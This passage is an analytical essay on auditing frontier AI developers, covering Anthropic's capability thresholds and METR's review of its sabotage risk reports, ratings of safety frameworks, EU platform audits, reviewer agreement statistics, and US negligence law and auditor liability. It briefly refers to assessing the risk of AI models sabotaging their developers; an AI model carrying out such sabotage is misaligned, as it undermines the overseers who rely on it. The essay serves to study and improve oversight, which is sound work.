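Anthropic responded by relying less on the judgement of whether a model had crossed the threshold. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, regardless of that judgement. If the risk of sabotage is low in either case, a mistake about the threshold does less damage. But writing the sabotage report also required difficult judgements, and METR thought several of its supporting claims were weak.

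Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous wording. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the threshold with the one based on a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Suppose AI tools let researchers do twice as much work, but a shortage of computing power means that capabilities improve only 50% faster. Reviewers who read the text differently would then disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, even if they had the same evidence and made no mistakes.

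Anthropic settled the point in April by specifying that it meant the pace of improvement in capabilities. Disagreements about meaning are easy to resolve once somebody notices them. A disagreement about how much the existing evidence proves is harder to resolve, though more testing may help. Testing cannot settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic argues, according to GovAI, that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broader reviews. That is a separate problem from reliability, because whether an organisation is well established does not settle how well it judges. The field lacks a long record of similar cases from which anyone could estimate how often reviewers make mistakes. GovAI's suggestion that Anthropic commit to working with new organisations would help, because reviewers can only build such a record by doing reviews.

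### What outside ratings of frameworks can tell us

People have more experience of rating the frameworks themselves, which should be easier than judging a capability determination because every rater can read the same public text. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, each with a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for example, a framework has to set a clear limit for each area of risk, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Scores run from 0% for a criterion the framework doesn't mention to 100% for one it fulfils to the highest standard, with five fixed scores in between.

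One researcher gave initial scores for how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning. The team repeated this until disagreements were "minimal".

This process probably caught many slips, but it does not show that independent raters would agree. A reviewer who sees a colleague's score of 50% may accept it, even if they would have given 25% on their own. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between those two scores, "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed", is not always sharp. In describing the method and its limits, they do not report how often the researchers agreed before discussing the scores.

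The results also depend on the weight given to each dimension of risk management. Stelling and colleagues weighted four dimensions equally, which put Anthropic one percentage point ahead of OpenAI, with G42 third. If they had left out governance and averaged the other three, OpenAI would have come first with about 33% and Anthropic second with about 29%. G42 would have fallen to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. Nothing suggests that this affected the score, but a second team of raters independent of SaferAI could have checked.

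Other organisations have rated the same companies and reached different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The non-profit Future of Life Institute also placed Google DeepMind above Meta in its AI Safety Index.

The raters were judging different things, so each could have applied its own criteria perfectly despite what looks like serious disagreement. Stelling and colleagues looked only at what each framework commits the company to do. They gave Meta credit for describing specific threat scenarios and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also count safety research and published reports on individual models, among other things. The comparison therefore shows how much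 the choice of criteria matters, but not whether two people applying the same criteria would agree.

### Europe's platform audits as a test

The European Union already requires private auditors to give opinions on whether companies manage risk well enough. Articles 34 and 35 of its Digital Services Act require the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" from their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures to reduce them. Article 37 requires each company to hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

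The rules require more than a check of procedure. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that auditors must analyse whether a platform has "diligently" identified and assessed its risks, and whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". They must also have technical competence, including the ability to audit algorithms. But most of the detailed instructions concern how the platform carried out its assessment, which gives auditors some room to concentrate on process.

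Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen reports from the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, published in late 2024. Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, wrote seventeen of them. On Articles 34 and 35, which cover risk assessment and mitigation, auditors mainly checked that the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure and had its paperwork in order. Most opinions were positive, some with comments. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative ones.

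The auditors were willing to fail their clients on other duties. According to the magazine Compact, every first-round report except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion. Of those eighteen services, auditors faulted only one on its risk assessment or its measures. In the second round, KPMG found that negative opinions were most common on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of reports. An auditor can check compliance by reading a sample of notices and their dates.

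Auditors appear to have avoided hard judgments about risk, which suggests that the platforms did not simply manage their risks better than they sent their notices. A platform must carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. In these three recommendations, no auditor named a feature that should have had an assessment, which would have required deciding what counts as critical.

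### Borrowed benchmarks and different methods

Auditors also took their criteria from the companies. According to Holznagel, EY's audit of Facebook copied the text of each legal duty and added "management's definition" of its terms where one was available. EY had agreed in writing with Meta, Facebook's parent company, that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. An auditor using this benchmark could report that a decision took 80 hours, but not whether 72 hours was already too slow. An auditor who judges an AI developer's determinations only against the developer's own thresholds faces the same limit.

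Holznagel gives an example of what this approach can miss. Platforms must let users see recommendations that are not based on a profile of them. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice. EY did not mention this as a problem, and Holznagel suggests this is because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors tested identical duties in four of the first-round reports.

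| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to find | Could not establish that the options had worked throughout the period |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to users known to be minors | Said it had validated how the platform sorts minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
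| Allow no targeting based on sensitive personal data | Noted that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

EY did not apply one method even across its own clients. At YouTube it looked for a change in the recommendations, while at Facebook and Instagram it looked for a working menu. Solarova and colleagues also noted that TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted to limits in the evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive ones for claims without supporting figures. A reader comparing these verdicts might conclude that TikTok had behaved worse, when its auditor may only have been more candid.

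Solarova and colleagues had a small sample and could read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may contain some of the missing methods and figures. But a similar problem appears in DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, which compares how auditors assessed eight platforms on a duty to let users declare commercial content. All eight passed, although the auditors apparently understood the duty differently. If they did, their identical verdicts are weak evidence of reliability.

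Relying on a company's own description of its system can make an auditor's opinion even worse. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the explanations TikTok gives users for its recommendations. On test accounts that had never posted a comment, TikTok explained 34% of the videos by saying that the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who only read the explanations would have thought they were informative, but could find out that many were false by setting up test accounts. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users in this way and observe how the system responds. The results can vary with the account details and session length, so two auditors would need to agree on these before comparing their findings.

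### Auditors who declined to answer

Four of the first-round services, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, received a disclaimer on their management of systemic risk, meaning the auditor gave no opinion. The European Commission was investigating all four. Albert reports that an industry group that includes the large accounting firms had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission might hold important evidence the auditors had not seen.

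Auditors can have good reason to decline to give a judgment when evidence is missing, but these auditors had access to the company, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip assessing a duty because a regulator is investigating the company's compliance with it. If auditors of AI developers did the same, they would decline to judge a model's safeguards just when a regulator had found reason to doubt them.

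The auditor FTI Consulting, by contrast, gave negative opinions on X's risk assessment and its measures even though the Commission was investigating both. Many of FTI's criticisms concerned gaps in the process, but it also questioned X's reasoning. X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and it had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought the policy could also create risk and that X should have assessed both effects.

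X declined to follow the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round the following year. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so the public couldn't learn whether it agreed with the first auditor.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that many auditors in the third round again declined to judge areas under investigation. For this reason, Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of the shopping site Shein. FTI, by contrast, rejected Pornhub's arguments against checking every visitor's age and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors. It also concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit products were effective enough, although AliExpress had rated its fraud risk "very low".

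KPMG had declined to judge AliExpress's management of these risks in the first round. The company's practices and the state of the investigation may have changed since then, but the choice of auditor seems to have affected whether the public got an answer. FTI's answer could still be wrong. The Commission has fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal and unsafe products, which is consistent with FTI's conclusion, but FTI may have taken the Commission's findings into account.

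The Commission's own decisions show that a judgement about adequacy can rest on facts that others can check. In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to carry out an appropriate risk assessment, and it later reached a preliminary view that Temu's measures were also inadequate. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission found that Temu asked sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, that it had not increased inspections as its listings grew, and that a trader whose shop Temu had closed could keep selling through another. Temu can dispute these findings before they become final. We cannot compare them with an auditor's opinion from the first two rounds because, according to KPMG, Temu had published no audit report by December 2025.

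AI developers' frameworks should be somewhat easier to judge than systemic risks, because a threshold for helping amateurs make biological weapons is less vague than a duty to consider a platform's effects on civic discourse. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) notes that methods for assessing systemic risks under Articles 34 and 37 are still missing. The most in-depth reviews of AI developers' risk reports have also come from specialists in testing models. The European experience is therefore better evidence that auditors will avoid judging adequacy when nobody makes them than that they would judge it badly. It also suggests that a legal duty to judge adequacy may not be enough to make them do it.

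### Measuring agreement

Each platform has one auditor a year, so the European reports cannot show how often two auditors would agree about the same case. To see how agreement could be measured, suppose two reviewers separately judge the same 20 capability determinations, with these results.

| | Reviewer B: adequate | Reviewer B: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: adequate | 12 | 3 | 15 |
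| Reviewer A: inadequate | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The reviewers agree on 15 of the 20 determinations, or 75%. This sounds respectable, but two people who both say "adequate" most of the time will often agree by luck. Reviewer A says "adequate" 75% of the time and Reviewer B 70% of the time. If they handed out their verdicts at random in these proportions, they would agree at a rate of

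(0.75 × 0.70) + (0.25 × 0.30) = 0.60

A statistic called kappa compares the actual agreement with this figure. It is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Here it is

(0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

The reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict, but by only a little over a third of the possible improvement. Their disagreements also fall where they matter most, on which determinations are inadequate. At least one reviewer found fault with eight determinations, but both found fault with only three of them. Reviewer A would have passed half of the six that Reviewer B called inadequate. A developer that received a bad verdict from B could switch to A and have an even chance of a better one without changing its model.

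A high rate of agreement can be even weaker evidence of reliability when nearly every verdict is favourable. Suppose two reviewers each pass 19 of the 20 determinations and object to a different one. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, but neither has confirmed the other's only objection. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. For the same reason, a long run of positive opinions on platforms' risk assessments is little evidence of whether the auditors could tell a good assessment from a bad one.

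Twenty cases are also too few for a firm estimate. With a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.375 runs from about −0.1 to 0.85, or from no real agreement to very good agreement. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.2 would take more than a hundred determinations. One developer is unlikely to make that many in a year, so researchers would have to pool cases from several companies and years.

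### What a blind duplicate review would show

The direct way to collect such figures is to have two qualified teams review the same determination without knowing each other's verdict. Both teams would receive the same documents, model access and audit criteria. Each would record its verdict, reasons and confidence before they compared notes. No one seems to have published a review of this kind for a frontier AI developer.

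METR reached its conclusions about Anthropic's risk reports after reading the company's argument, so its reviews are not a substitute for a duplicate review. A team in a duplicate review could write down a provisional verdict based on the test results before reading the developer's argument. If many verdicts then moved towards the developer's, either the argument had supplied something important or the reviewers were deferring to it. Their written reasons should help to distinguish the two.

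The teams' reasons would be useful even when their verdicts matched. Two teams might both call a determination inadequate, one because the testers allowed too few attempts and the other because the tasks left out laboratory work. Counting only the verdicts would record this as agreement, although each team had missed the other's objection. When the verdicts differed, the reasons would show whether the teams had read the threshold differently, drawn different conclusions from the same scores or tolerated different amounts of risk. The organisers could then clarify the threshold and give the same file to a new pair of teams. Greater agreement would show that the original wording had caused some of the disagreement.

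A duplicate review alone cannot establish that either team is right, particularly if both come from the same small research community and share the same assumptions. Organisers could test accuracy by including some cases with known answers. They could give reviewers a file containing only single-attempt results for a model like the one in the earlier example, which looks safe until testers allow ten attempts per task. A good reviewer would ask for more attempts or run them. Organisers could also include sound determinations to see whether reviewers invent faults to look rigorous.

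The main obstacles are cost and secrecy, since the developer would have to open its records to two teams instead of one. Using models the developer has already replaced would reduce the security risk. Organisers could also compare the teams' verdicts with what people later learned about each model, as long as the teams did not already know it. Teams would probably recognise a famous model, so some of the records would have to come from models the developer never released.

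Auditors could also use the results to decide how to word their reports. If independent teams usually agree on whether a test was too weak but not on how dangerous the model is, an auditor could report weak testing as a finding and the level of danger as an opinion, with a stated degree of confidence. The developer could then fix the test without waiting for experts to agree about the danger.

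## How the audit's scope changes legal exposure

A developer may accept that auditors can judge its safeguards but still not want their judgement in writing. If an auditor reports that a safeguard is inadequate and someone later uses the model to do harm, the victims could use the report to show that the developer knew of the danger. A report that covers only procedural compliance, such as whether documents were signed and dated, seems less likely to provide that evidence.

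In discussing why employees withhold information from reviewers, Homewood and colleagues warn that a review may establish negligence in later proceedings if it reveals "awareness of potential harms without appropriate responses". They are writing about compliance reviews, so they see this risk even in a narrow audit. The risk they describe also depends on the company failing to respond, so a company that fixes what the auditor finds is in a better position.

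The rules below are from US law unless another country is named, and they vary by state. The leading cases concern shipping and financial accounts, so how courts would apply them to AI audits is partly guesswork.

### What an injured person has to prove

An article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, explains that frontier developers can already be liable under American law. A company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. If it fails to take reasonable care in developing, storing or releasing an AI system, and the system causes physical harm or property damage, it may have to pay the victims for its negligence. The victims must show that the company was negligent and that its negligence caused their injury.

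A well-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to divide the cost of a barge that sank in New York harbour in 1944. Six barges had drifted away after two men adjusted the mooring lines badly, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose, and nobody noticed the leak.

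Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He wrote that the owner would be liable if the burden of adequate precautions (*B*) was less than the probability that the barge would break away (*P*) multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*). Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, and so could not recover the full loss from the sinking. He added that the risk changes with place and time, and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. Similarly, a developer might reasonably omit a safeguard for a weak model but be negligent to omit it for a stronger one.

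Few safeguards remove a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is between a safeguard's cost and the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point. It would save

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

in expected harm. A company that leaves it out saves $2 million by exposing other people to an expected loss of $5 million, which looks negligent.

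The answer depends heavily on how much the safeguard reduces the risk. At $2 million, it breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If it cuts the risk by only 0.3 points, it saves $1.5 million, and leaving it out looks reasonable. The burden can also include more than the purchase price. If the safeguard would delay a useful product at a cost of another $4 million, the total burden of $6 million exceeds the $5 million saved by a one-point reduction in risk. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, so in practice the formula is mainly useful for identifying which facts the two sides will dispute.

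### What an adequacy report adds to the evidence

An adequacy review can document all of these facts. A reviewer might write that testers allowed one attempt per task when a determined user would make ten, which suggests that *P* is higher than the company thought. The reviewer's threat model might include an estimate of how many people an attack could hurt, which gives *L*. A recommendation to install a particular filter may include the filter's price, which gives *B*. The report's date shows when the company learned all this. Without the report, the victims' lawyers would have to hire their own experts and reconstruct the test from old records. A procedural auditor would normally report only that staff ran the test on time and sent the results to the right officials.

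The report would not settle the case. If the reviewer estimates that the filter would cut the risk by 0.1 to 2 percentage points, the expected saving ranges from $500,000 to $10 million. The victims would quote the higher figure and the company the lower one, and each side could call experts to support its view.

Written warnings matter most for punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. According to the forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current American law greatly limits these damages. In California, for example, victims need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company that read a warning and ignored it is more exposed to a finding of malice than one that never received it.

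### Who can obtain the report

In American federal courts, each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, as long as the request is proportionate and the documents are not privileged. Marking an audit report "confidential" does not exempt it, although a judge can limit who sees it. An unpublished report may therefore still reach lawyers for people who say the AI system harmed them.

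Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Homewood and colleagues count this as an advantage of hiring a law firm as the reviewer, because in many jurisdictions privilege can protect sensitive communications and findings from the review. But it does not protect the underlying facts, so people harmed by the AI system could still ask for the test logs. A company would also find it hard to describe a review as legal advice if it commissioned the review mainly to improve safety or reassure the public. The company usually loses the protection if it shows the report to outsiders.

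An audit kept privileged therefore loses much of its public value. Homewood and colleagues say that a review kept entirely secret gives outsiders no assurance, though secrecy may make managers and employees more willing to cooperate. They also describe a compromise, common for security certificates in the technology industry. The company announces that a review took place, perhaps with the overall result, and shows the report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders then get a verdict without the reasons, which helps them little if qualified reviewers often disagree. The company also can't count on using the favourable parts in court, because American courts generally don't let a party rely on favourable privileged advice while withholding the rest.

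A new Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028 and gives developers 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company could hardly claim that a report it has to publish is confidential legal advice, although it might try to protect the redacted passages. The developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, so anyone who sues will know that the full report exists and who has it.

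### How a procedural finding can hurt

A procedural auditor can also produce damaging evidence, and it may be easier to use. Suppose a company tells customers that it gives each model ten attempts at every task, and the auditor finds that staff allowed only one. Showing that the company's statement was false doesn't require estimating a probability or the cost of a safeguard.

Homewood and colleagues list the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers among the legal authorities that may apply to frontier developers. The Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which could include a false claim about testing. According to WSGR Data Advisor, Illinois, New York and California also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, but exempt statements made in good faith. A company that repeats its claim about ten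 attempts after reading the auditor's report would have difficulty showing good faith. It could also mislead people by advertising a clean procedural audit as proof that its model is safe.

Breaking a framework can also bring statutory penalties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and New York's penalties have the same structure. These duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. This is small compared with the damages a court might award for a major accident.

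But a violation could also help the victims win those damages. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of American law that many courts consult but do not have to follow, treats an unexcused violation of a statute as negligence if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Because all three states require large developers to follow their own frameworks, victims could argue that skipping a promised test was negligent in itself, without having to show that the test was worth its cost.

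This argument works only if the skipped test contributed to the accident, which would be hard to show for a test that finished three days late. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that all three laws reserve the term "catastrophic risk" for certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people at once, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. A court might also decide that the laws were not designed to prevent smaller accidents. The $500 million harm in the example would fall short of the threshold unless the accident also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

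The Restatement also excuses some violations, including when the person took reasonable care to comply or when complying would have created a greater risk of physical harm. A developer that replaced a prescribed test with a better one, as Anthropic believed it had done under its 2023 policy, might rely on the second excuse. It would need evidence that the new test was safer, which a procedural auditor would not have gathered.

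### Why a clean procedural audit is a limited defence

If the auditor finds no broken promises, the company can show that it followed its framework, and it may also be able to show that it did what its competitors do. Both facts help its defense, but neither is decisive. Sections 13 and 16 of the Restatement treat compliance with custom or a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find the defendant negligent.

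The classic case on custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also written by Learned Hand. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather. A gale struck the next day and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening weather, and four other tows had taken shelter. The tugs missed the forecasts because their crews' private radios were not working and the owner had not supplied any.

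Only one towing company in the area routinely equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had followed common practice. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. He held the tugs liable. Formally, the case concerned whether the tugs were fit for their voyage, but later courts have applied the principle widely. In 2023 a federal court in Wisconsin cited it alongside another ruling that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent.

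A framework a developer writes for itself should carry no more weight than industry custom. Even a developer whose framework matches its peers' could fall short of what a court expects.

*The T.J. Hooper* also suggests that a developer can't safely avoid liability by choosing not to look. The tugs' masters didn't know that forecasters expected the weather to worsen because the owner hadn't taken care to equip the tugs with working radios, which were cheap and reasonably reliable. A developer that runs one attempt per task to avoid seeing the result of ten is in a similar position if ten attempts are affordable and competent testers know they matter.

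Hand also observed that when some companies have thought a device necessary, a court may conclude that they were right and the others were "too slack". People harmed by another developer's model could try the same argument about audits, pointing out that Anthropic let METR examine its reasoning. The argument would be easier to make if several developers had done so.

A favourable adequacy opinion could be a better defence than a clean procedural audit, because the court will ask whether the company's precautions were reasonable. The company can show that independent specialists examined the threat, the tests and the safeguards and thought them reasonable. This would also support a claim that it made its public statements about risk in good faith. The opinion is much weaker evidence if the company withheld information from the reviewers or changed the model afterwards. Brundage and colleagues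 warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each conclusion to state the model version and safety settings it covers. A mixed opinion could help both sides. In METR's May 2026 review, for example, the company could quote the conclusion that the risk was very low, and its opponents could quote the criticism of the company's evidence.

### What the three states say about private lawsuits

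The new state laws give most of the power to enforce them to public officials.

| State | Can a private person sue under the Act? | Who can seek civil penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The Act expressly creates no private right to sue | Attorney general |
| New York | The Act expressly creates no private right to sue | Attorney general |
| California | The Act has no comparable express bar, and covered employees can sue over retaliation | Attorney general |

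In Illinois and New York, a member of the public can't sue simply because a developer skipped a test its framework required. But someone injured by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In Illinois, the published audit report could help that person decide what to ask for, and may itself serve as evidence. Courts would have to decide whether the bar on private suits also prevents victims from using a violation as proof of negligence.

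Employees in California can go to court themselves to seek an order stopping retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to WSGR Data Advisor. If a tester lost her job after complaining about weak evaluations, her lawsuit could expose the company's internal documents even without an audit.

### One flawed test under three arrangements

The earlier example of a flawed biology test shows how these rules work together. Staff followed the framework by allowing one attempt per task, and the model scored below the warning level, although ten attempts would have raised its score to about 97%. The company then released the model without the $2 million safeguard.

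Suppose the model has a 2% chance of contributing to a $500 million harm, and the safeguard would reduce that chance to 1%. The developer pays only if the harm occurs and the victims prove negligence. The table's probabilities of proving negligence are invented, and its costs exclude legal fees, penalties and the price of the audit.

| Arrangement | What the auditor puts in writing | Chance that victims prove negligence | Expected cost to the developer |
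|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | Nothing | 40% | 2% × 40% × $500m = $4m |
| Procedural audit | Staff followed the framework | 35% | 2% × 35% × $500m = $3.5m |
| Adequacy review, and the company adds the safeguard | One attempt was too few | 10% | 1% × 10% × $500m + $2m = $2.5m |
| Adequacy review, and the company ignores it | One attempt was too few | 80% | 2% × 80% × $500m = $8m |

Without an audit, the victims have to persuade a court that a competent developer would have allowed more attempts, and the company can reply that nobody had warned it. After a procedural audit, the company can also say that it kept its promises, but the victims can answer that the framework asked for too little. If an adequacy review finds a problem, the company is in a much worse legal position if it ignores the finding and a better one if it acts on it.

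If the framework had promised ten attempts, the procedural auditor would report a broken promise, and the company could face a penalty and a deception claim. If the company corrected the breach by repeating the test properly, it would see the 97% score and learn what an adequacy reviewer would have told it. It would then face the same choice between adding the safeguard and ignoring the danger.

These figures favour a company that looks for problems and fixes them only if victims have more than a 25% chance of proving negligence without an audit. If that chance were 10% instead of 40%, the company's expected cost with no audit would be $1 million, less than the $2.5 million it would pay after a review and a fix. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish liability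 when harm occurs. If so, a developer that cares only about its own costs may do best by avoiding an adequacy review. The difficulty of proving negligence is a better legal argument for avoiding one than the claim that ignorance is a defence, but avoiding it leaves the public facing $5 million more in expected harm.

The incentive would change if victims did not have to prove negligence. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was careful. In the example, the company's expected cost with no audit would then be 2% × $500 million, or $10 million. With a review and the safeguard, it would be $5 million plus $2 million, or $7 million. The company would expect to save $3 million by finding and fixing the problem, and its choice would no longer depend on what the victims could find in its files.

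Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests a smaller change, in which courts would adapt the malfunction doctrine for negligence law. In product cases, that doctrine can let a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. If victims could use the model's behaviour to infer negligence, they would have less need of a written warning.

### What the auditor risks

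Auditors also have legal reasons to limit what they examine. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors typically have far less money than developers or insurers, and may face liability out of proportion to their fees and their contribution to the harm. Suppose a small firm charges $400,000 for an adequacy review and has a 1% chance of having to pay $50 million if it misses a danger. Its expected liability is $500,000, which is more than its fee. The firm could charge more, buy insurance if it is available, or decline the work. It could also agree to report only whether staff followed the framework, which is easier to get right and to defend.

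Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to refuse the highest-risk systems, where independent assessment is most valuable. They also note that a developer might sue an auditor over an honest but unfavourable report that damages its sales or share price. In such a suit, an auditor who wrote "the safeguards were inadequate" would have more to defend than one who wrote "the board received the papers after release".

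Courts have long had to decide when auditors are liable to people who did not hire them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. A lender that relied on the certificate lost its money and sued. New York's highest court held that the accountants did not owe the lender a duty of care merely because it had relied on their work, although they could still be liable for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless mistake would otherwise expose accountants to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people.

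The ruling protects auditors in New York from some claims by third parties, which reduces the legal risk of giving a broad opinion. But it concerned a lender's financial loss, so it does not settle what an AI auditor would owe to people who are physically hurt. A closer comparison is a 1995 House of Lords case about a ship inspection society whose surveyor had allowed a damaged vessel to sail. The ship sank, and the court held that the society owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo. That case also concerned property rather than injury, and an international convention already limited what the ship's operator had to pay.

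Legal protection could encourage auditors to take on adequacy reviews, but it could also make them less careful. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a limited safe harbour, which would protect auditors from liability if they test in good faith under disclosed rules, follow established best practices and report their findings responsibly. They especially want to avoid a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit was supposed to cover. Developers could offer some of this protection now by promising in their contracts not to retaliate against auditors for critical findings.

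### Safe harbours for developers

Legislators could also protect developers that submit to audits. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises a panel discussion, includes safe harbours among six tools for governing AI. Supporters argue that liability shields would make the law more predictable and encourage companies to reduce risk. A shield could also remove a company's fear that an honest review would give its opponents their best evidence.

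A liability shield could also remove the company's reason to act on the review's findings. In the example, a company that ignores the reviewer expects to pay $8 million in damages. If the law protected every audited company, that cost would fall to zero, and the company could save $2 million by leaving out the safeguard. The public would still face the higher risk, and victims would bear their own losses.

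A liability shield that required only procedural compliance would be especially generous, because a developer could promise to test a model with a single attempt per task, keep the promise and be protected from the consequences of a bad test. Legislators would in effect reverse *The T.J. Hooper* and let each company set its own standard of care. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented even with best practices.

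Illinois has a different kind of safe harbour. A developer can declare that it will follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's rules, but WSGR Data Advisor notes that failing to meet that standard violates the Illinois law. The safe harbour spares the developer from following two sets of rules but does not promise immunity from negligence claims.

A narrower law could protect the auditor's report instead of the developer's conduct. For example, it might bar victims from using an adequacy finding as evidence if the company fixed the problem within 60 days, but still let them obtain the test logs and sue over the harm. Victims would sometimes lose useful evidence. Courts would also have to decide whether each fix was adequate before applying the protection, because a procedural auditor could confirm only that the company had installed a safeguard in time.

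## What past audit failures show

Supporters of broader audits often point to disasters that followed a clean audit report. If auditors regularly confirm that a company followed its procedures but miss a serious danger, the case for judging adequacy is strong. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but inquiries into particular disasters show what the auditors checked, what they missed, and whether a broader scope would have helped.

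### A good report six months before an explosion

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of Exxon, ran three gas plants at Longford, Victoria. On September 25, 1998, a vessel in the oldest plant broke open and the escaping gas caught fire. Two employees died and eight were injured. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* puts the cost at about A$1.3 billion and the number affected at 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses.

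Pumps that circulated hot oil had stopped that morning. Without the oil, a vessel that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C, and its steel became brittle. When workers got the oil flowing again, the uneven warming cracked the vessel. Esso had not trained its operators or supervisors to recognise this danger, and their operating manual had no instructions for a loss of oil flow.

Esso managed safety through a system of eleven elements, from risk assessment to staff training, based on Exxon's guidelines. In March and April 1998 an external team assessed Esso's use of the system and concluded that Esso had applied it successfully, with management highly involved. After the explosion, a Royal Commission found serious gaps in risk assessment, training and operating procedures, and decided that the team's method must have been flawed.

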